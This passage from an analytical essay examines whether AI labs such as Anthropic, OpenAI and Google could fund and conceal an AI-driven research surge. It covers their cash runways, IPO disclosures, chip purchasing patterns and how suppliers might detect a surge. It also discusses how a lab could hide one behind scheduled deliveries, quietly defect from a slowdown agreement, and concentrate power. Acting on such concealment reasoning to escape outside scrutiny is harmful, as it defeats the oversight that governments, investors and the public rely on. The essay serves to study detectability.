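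These conditions matter less to Anthropic than they did before it sold shares. The Google and Amazon facilities provide at most $35 billion, which would last less than five months if Anthropic had no revenue. Google's $20 billion portion may already be smaller, because it falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and Google was one of the buyers in the private sale in November. Anthropic already has the $117.6 billion from the share sales and keeps it whatever happens to its revenue. A lab with a few months of cash and similar supplier agreements would have much less freedom to turn customers away.

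### What Anthropic told investors

Raising money takes time, and a company usually reveals more as it gets closer to receiving the money. Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus to the SEC on June 1, 2026. Its announcement that day did not include the number of shares, the price, or anything about its research. The prospectus became public on October 26, although Reuters saw a draft in September. Anthropic received the money on November 20, nearly six months after submitting the first draft.

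A private sale can be faster and reveal less publicly. Private investors can ask for detailed information, but they usually have to keep it confidential. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, five months before it published any accounts.

The public prospectus revealed much more. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the October version included a warning of "existential risk to humanity". A week later, on November 2, Anthropic added a warning that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

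The full passage, given at length in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), is more cautious than that. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expected from its next models. It had concluded that no current model crossed the threshold, but was still assessing the data. It also said it did not intend to let Claude design new leading models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control.

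Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and might fail to again. This limits what investor disclosure can achieve, because a lab cannot warn investors about a surge it has not recognised, and a fast surge could be well under way by the time the lab has analysed the data.

Still, investors learned more from the prospectus than the public did in August, when Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. The share sale is probably part of the reason. US law lets investors sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important, so a company selling shares has good reason to mention a risk it knows about. A company that is not selling shares generally does not have to announce every important development as it happens.

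A company also has reasons to exaggerate how close it is to a breakthrough. IT之家 notes that sceptics could treat the warning as advertising, since a prospectus has to attract buyers as well as inform them. Mowshowitz reads the October version as presenting "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company told investors it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this.

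The warning did not put investors off. On November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company and its existing shareholders ended up selling more shares than that, at $83 each. The price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). So a lab may be able to disclose that a surge is close and still raise all the money it wants.

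Anthropic now has the cash, so it does not have to raise money again for a surge in 2027. Its quarterly accounts will still show its revenue, so a large diversion of chips from customers would eventually show up as lost sales. A smaller diversion would be hard to distinguish from weaker demand or lower prices. Revenue growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

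Under US accounting rules, a company's managers must consider each time they publish accounts whether it can meet its obligations for another year, and disclose any substantial doubt. In the case with no revenue, Anthropic's cash would run out around the start of December 2028, so it might have to warn investors from about December 2027. That would give it about 14 months before the warning, compared with 26 months before the cash ran out.

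### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI has been much further than Anthropic from covering its own costs. The Information reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $7.8 billion on revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so it spent about $2.80 for each dollar it earned. Anthropic spent $1.03 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A lab's finances can change quickly, however. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later, it spent 55% of its revenue on compute, mainly because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already committed to. OpenAI's 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to its finances at the end of 2026.

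Outsiders do not have the figures to calculate OpenAI's current runway. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted its own draft prospectus and that a listing "may be a while". On December 4, EconoTimes still described the listing as a possibility.

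Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, or more than $4 billion a month. If OpenAI moved chips from customers to research, it would have to cover more of that bill from savings or investors. EconoTimes reported that the company had recently lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. That is still a very high valuation and does not suggest that investors have lost interest, but a lab that is still negotiating with investors has to show them strong sales, which makes it harder to turn customers away.

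### Google's own profits

Google can pay for a surge from its other businesses. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported that its operations brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025, mostly from advertising. Alphabet spent about $91 billion of that on data centres and other equipment. The remaining $73 billion or so would have covered all of Anthropic's committed payments for the year after September 2026.

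Google DeepMind also does not need its own customers to pay for its research. If it stopped releasing models for six months, Google's search and advertising businesses would still earn money.

Google's spare cash has been shrinking, though. At the start of 2026, Alphabet planned to roughly double its spending on equipment, to between $175 billion and $185 billion, more than its operations brought in during 2025. It has also sold bonds to help fund the expansion. Alphabet could postpone some of that building to pay for research, but Anthropic has signed contracts for most of its future capacity and would owe the money anyway.

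A surge at Google would also be harder for investors to notice. Alphabet publishes quarterly accounts but does not report DeepMind's costs separately. An extra $5 billion of research spending in one quarter would be more than 25% of Anthropic's total operating expenses. Alphabet had more than $400 billion of revenue in 2025, so its investors could easily mistake the same increase for part of the general growth in AI spending.

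## Whether a lab that could manage without new compute would still buy more

Anthropic and Google could each pay for a surge of several months without outside help, but both might keep buying chips during it. A surge makes chips more useful, so a lab with money to spend might buy more even if it didn't need them to continue its research.

### Why better software can raise demand for chips

Early in 2025, many commentators expected better algorithms to reduce spending on chips, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, V3, with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models.

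Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* gives two reasons why better algorithms would probably lead labs to spend more on compute. First, a lab can expect a better model from a training run of any given size, which makes very large runs more worthwhile. Second, AI becomes cheaper to use. If it is a good substitute for other things people pay for, such as human labour, customers will buy so much more of it that their total spending on AI rises.

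The pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold. So better algorithms don't always reduce spending, but these figures don't show that they caused the increase. Epoch AI warns against assuming that efficiency always increases consumption, an idea known as the Jevons paradox. Efficiency gains have often increased water use, but they now usually reduce energy use.

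Computers are a closer comparison. Spending on them grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy, possibly because most buyers had what they needed. Spending on AI could follow the same path if AI stops taking over new kinds of work. A lack of new uses is unlikely to limit demand inside a lab during a surge, because Anthropic says its staff already have "far more" new ideas and projects "than we have the capacity to pursue".

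Anthropic's formula for effective compute gives a simple argument for buying more. Suppose a lab has 100 units of physical capacity and its researchers have found multipliers worth 8x in total. Ten more units of capacity now add 80 units of effective compute, up from ten before the multipliers. That is still only a 10% gain, so the lab has a stronger reason to buy only if a 10% gain is worth more to it than before. It probably is during a surge, because AI researchers produce more ideas to test and a lab does best by adding compute as its research labour becomes more productive.

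A lab might also buy chips to find improvements that small experiments miss. The largest past advances were of this kind, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more cautious about what this means for a surge, because some earlier studies also underestimated the pace of software progress, and correcting that makes a surge look more likely.

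AI can also make it easier to use whatever chips are for sale. Adapting Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, according to the Anthropic video that Willison transcribed. A lab whose AI can do this can buy chips from more suppliers.

### Rivals and the lab's own plans

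Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that the market for this compute is "intensely competitive", as Forlini reports. If Anthropic turned down scarce chips because it could manage without them, a competitor could take them and start its own research surge.

Anthropic is also unlikely to slow down alone, because it has told investors that it will lose to rivals unless AI improves AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, although the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, takes the company's warnings about self-improvement to mean that it needs more compute to speed up its research. Anthropic has a commercial reason to tell investors that more chips will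 bring more progress, but it has also signed contracts on that basis.

A successful surge would give the lab another reason to buy chips, because customers would want more of its much better model than its existing serving compute could supply. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab short of capacity can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and probably more expensive compute. A lab that had already diverted chips from serving customers would face this choice sooner.

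Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is the closest thing to a test. While METR was finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving twice as fast as before, the company was buying short-term compute at a premium, even as compute took a growing share of its revenue. Faster research did not make Anthropic cut back on compute, but sales were also growing quickly, so research may not have been the reason for the purchases.

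Anthropic's managers would also be unusually free to decide against buying more chips, because ordinary shareholders would have little power to overrule them. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' profits.

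### Reasons to wait

A lab's best reason to place no new orders is probably that large deliveries are already on the way. Anthropic, for example, expects to gain far more capacity over the next year than it could free by cutting off its customers. Chips ordered during a short surge would arrive too late to help with it but would still be useful afterwards, so long lead times are a weaker reason to hold off if the lab is planning beyond the surge.

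Renting chips that are already running avoids the delay, but it costs more and may alert a competitor. Secrecy matters most if other labs have agreed to slow down. Anthropic warns that under such an agreement "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. A lab breaking the agreement would have a strong reason to use the chips it already had rather than make a conspicuous purchase.

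A lab may also want to see whether the surge lasts before it commits money for many years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that investors also prefer to wait for evidence, increasing spending tenfold at a time and checking the returns before each new step. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. A lab with plenty of cash can skip investors' checks, but it still has to pay for the chips if the surge fades.

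Finally, a lab might hold back from buying more compute for safety reasons. According to IT之家's translation of its prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI could improve the company's models faster than the company can develop and test safeguards for them. Extra chips would make that problem worse unless the lab used them for safety work.

Long lead times are a reason not to build new data centres, while cost and secrecy are mainly reasons not to rent compute. A lab with large chip deliveries coming could reasonably do neither for a few months, and its stock of chips would still grow.

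### Planned purchases and departures from the plan

A purchase is evidence of a surge only if a lab is more likely to make it during a surge than at other times. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of a surge after seeing the purchase = odds before × (chance of the purchase during a surge ÷ chance of it otherwise)

Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab is in a surge. The lab then receives a delivery it scheduled a year earlier. The delivery would have arrived with or without a surge, so the supplier should still think the chance is 5%.

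Now suppose the lab asks for a large block of chips outside its schedule. If a lab would do this 60% of the time during a surge and 20% of the time otherwise, the estimated chance of a surge rises to about 14%. If strong customer demand leads labs to make such requests half the time even without a surge, the estimate rises only to about 6%. These percentages are invented, but they show that even an unplanned purchase can be weak evidence of a surge in a fast-growing industry.

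The delivery schedule for the Google TPUs that Anthropic is leasing, for example, could hide a surge. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead a group that is lending $34.5 billion for the chips. The group releases the money as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects it to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If a surge began halfway through the schedule, the next racks would still arrive on time, so the lenders would learn nothing from the deliveries. If Anthropic asked for the remaining racks six months early, the lenders and Broadcom, which guarantees much of the debt, would probably ask why.

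Broadcom, Apollo and another investment firm, Blackstone, intend to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Later purchases could become just as routine, because a lab could add to its orders under such a programme without negotiating an unusual deal.

Anthropic's rental of compute from SpaceX clearly departed from plan, and it grew sharply while the company's research was speeding up. A research surge could explain this, but so could customer demand and Anthropic's earlier underestimate of its needs. Outsiders could not tell which was the main cause.

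An outsider has to know a lab's purchasing plan to notice a departure from it. An unplanned order would have to stand out against an average of $47 billion in new deals a month, the rate implied by The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The Morningstar analyst wanted Anthropic to reveal how much of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, and when it would have power. Investors want those details to judge whether the company can meet demand, but the same details would make an unplanned purchase easier to spot.

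A lab could try to prepare for a secret surge by ordering far more chips than its customers need. That would take more foresight than Anthropic has shown, since it admits that it has missed large increases in its own research speed. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, reports that Anthropic has to plan for both uncertainty and exponential growth. If it orders chips for rapid customer growth, it might still end up with enough for a surge it hadn't planned.

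Continuing to buy compute would hide a research surge less well if the lab's revenue stopped growing. If the lab kept accepting deliveries while its sales fell, investors would want to know what it was using the new chips for, even if the deliveries were on schedule.

### When software gains slow

Software can improve only so far on a fixed stock of chips. To keep accelerating after that, a lab would need better chips, and eventually many more of them.

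Forethought describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing methods. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and produce more chips. The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough.

| Loop | Work AI would take over | Chance that progress accelerates with this loop and those above it | Possible increase in effective compute from this loop |
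|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | About 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, mining materials | About 90% | About 100,000-fold |

The chances apply only if AI can do all the work in each loop and no regulation or conflict interferes. The last figure covers only what energy captured on Earth could support.

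Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar can buy, compared with Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 doublings for software. The return on hardware research would be lower if the amount of thinking increased but the laboratories and equipment did not. Still, the chip technology loop could keep progress accelerating, though more slowly, after the software loop had become too weak to do so alone.

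A lab could do part of this work in-house by having its AI design a chip for existing factories. A manufacturer can often start making a new design without refitting its factory. Better manufacturing machines take longer because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips, would have to build them, and chipmakers would have to install them.

The lab would also need knowledge from other companies. Chip engineers learn much of what they know from more experienced colleagues, and few chip engineers work at AI labs. Many experiments require physical equipment. To use its best AI on these problems, the lab would have to give chip companies access to it or persuade them to share what they know. Either way, the companies would get a good idea of what the AI could do.

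A new design project might not look suspicious at first, because Anthropic already works closely with chip manufacturers to adapt hardware to its needs, according to Sozai's summary of the Rao interview. The chip production loop would be much harder to hide, since it involves mines, construction sites and new factories. Anthropic doubts that self-improving AI would immediately change industrial production.

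### Whether the lab could get far enough ahead first

A lab's need for chipmakers could end its secrecy well before its software gains run out. New chip technology takes many months to reach production, so a lab that wanted to avoid a slowdown would have to approach other companies while its software was still improving quickly. If experiments needed ever more compute, it would have to approach them even earlier.

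However, a lab that already had a large lead might accept a slowdown. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a software surge raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, while progress from better and more numerous chips starts slowly. If the surge took a year and rivals kept to the recent pace of about tenfold a year, the lab would finish a hundredfold ahead. Its rivals would need two more years to catch up, even if it made no further progress. The lab could keep quiet until the surge ended and then order chips, which would arrive in 12 to 18 months, while it was still ahead.

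The same surge spread over two years would leave the lab only tenfold ahead, a lead of one year, and its rivals could catch up before the new chips arrived. Rivals could close the gap sooner if they had surges of their own or learned how the lab made its gains.

A hundredfold lead may not be decisive, either. By Forethought's estimates, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes somewhat more than a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so the lab would be less than one such jump ahead. That lead would be very valuable commercially, but governments and chipmakers would probably still have time to respond.

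They might not have time in Forethought's rapid scenario, in which software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months. That is nearly two such jumps, and Forethought thinks a large enough software surge could concentrate power in a single company. The resulting AI would also shorten the delays in improving and producing chips, so hardware progress might take over without a noticeable slowdown. Chipmakers could still refuse to work with the lab, which would limit how much further it could go, but the lab would keep its existing models and the chips to run them.
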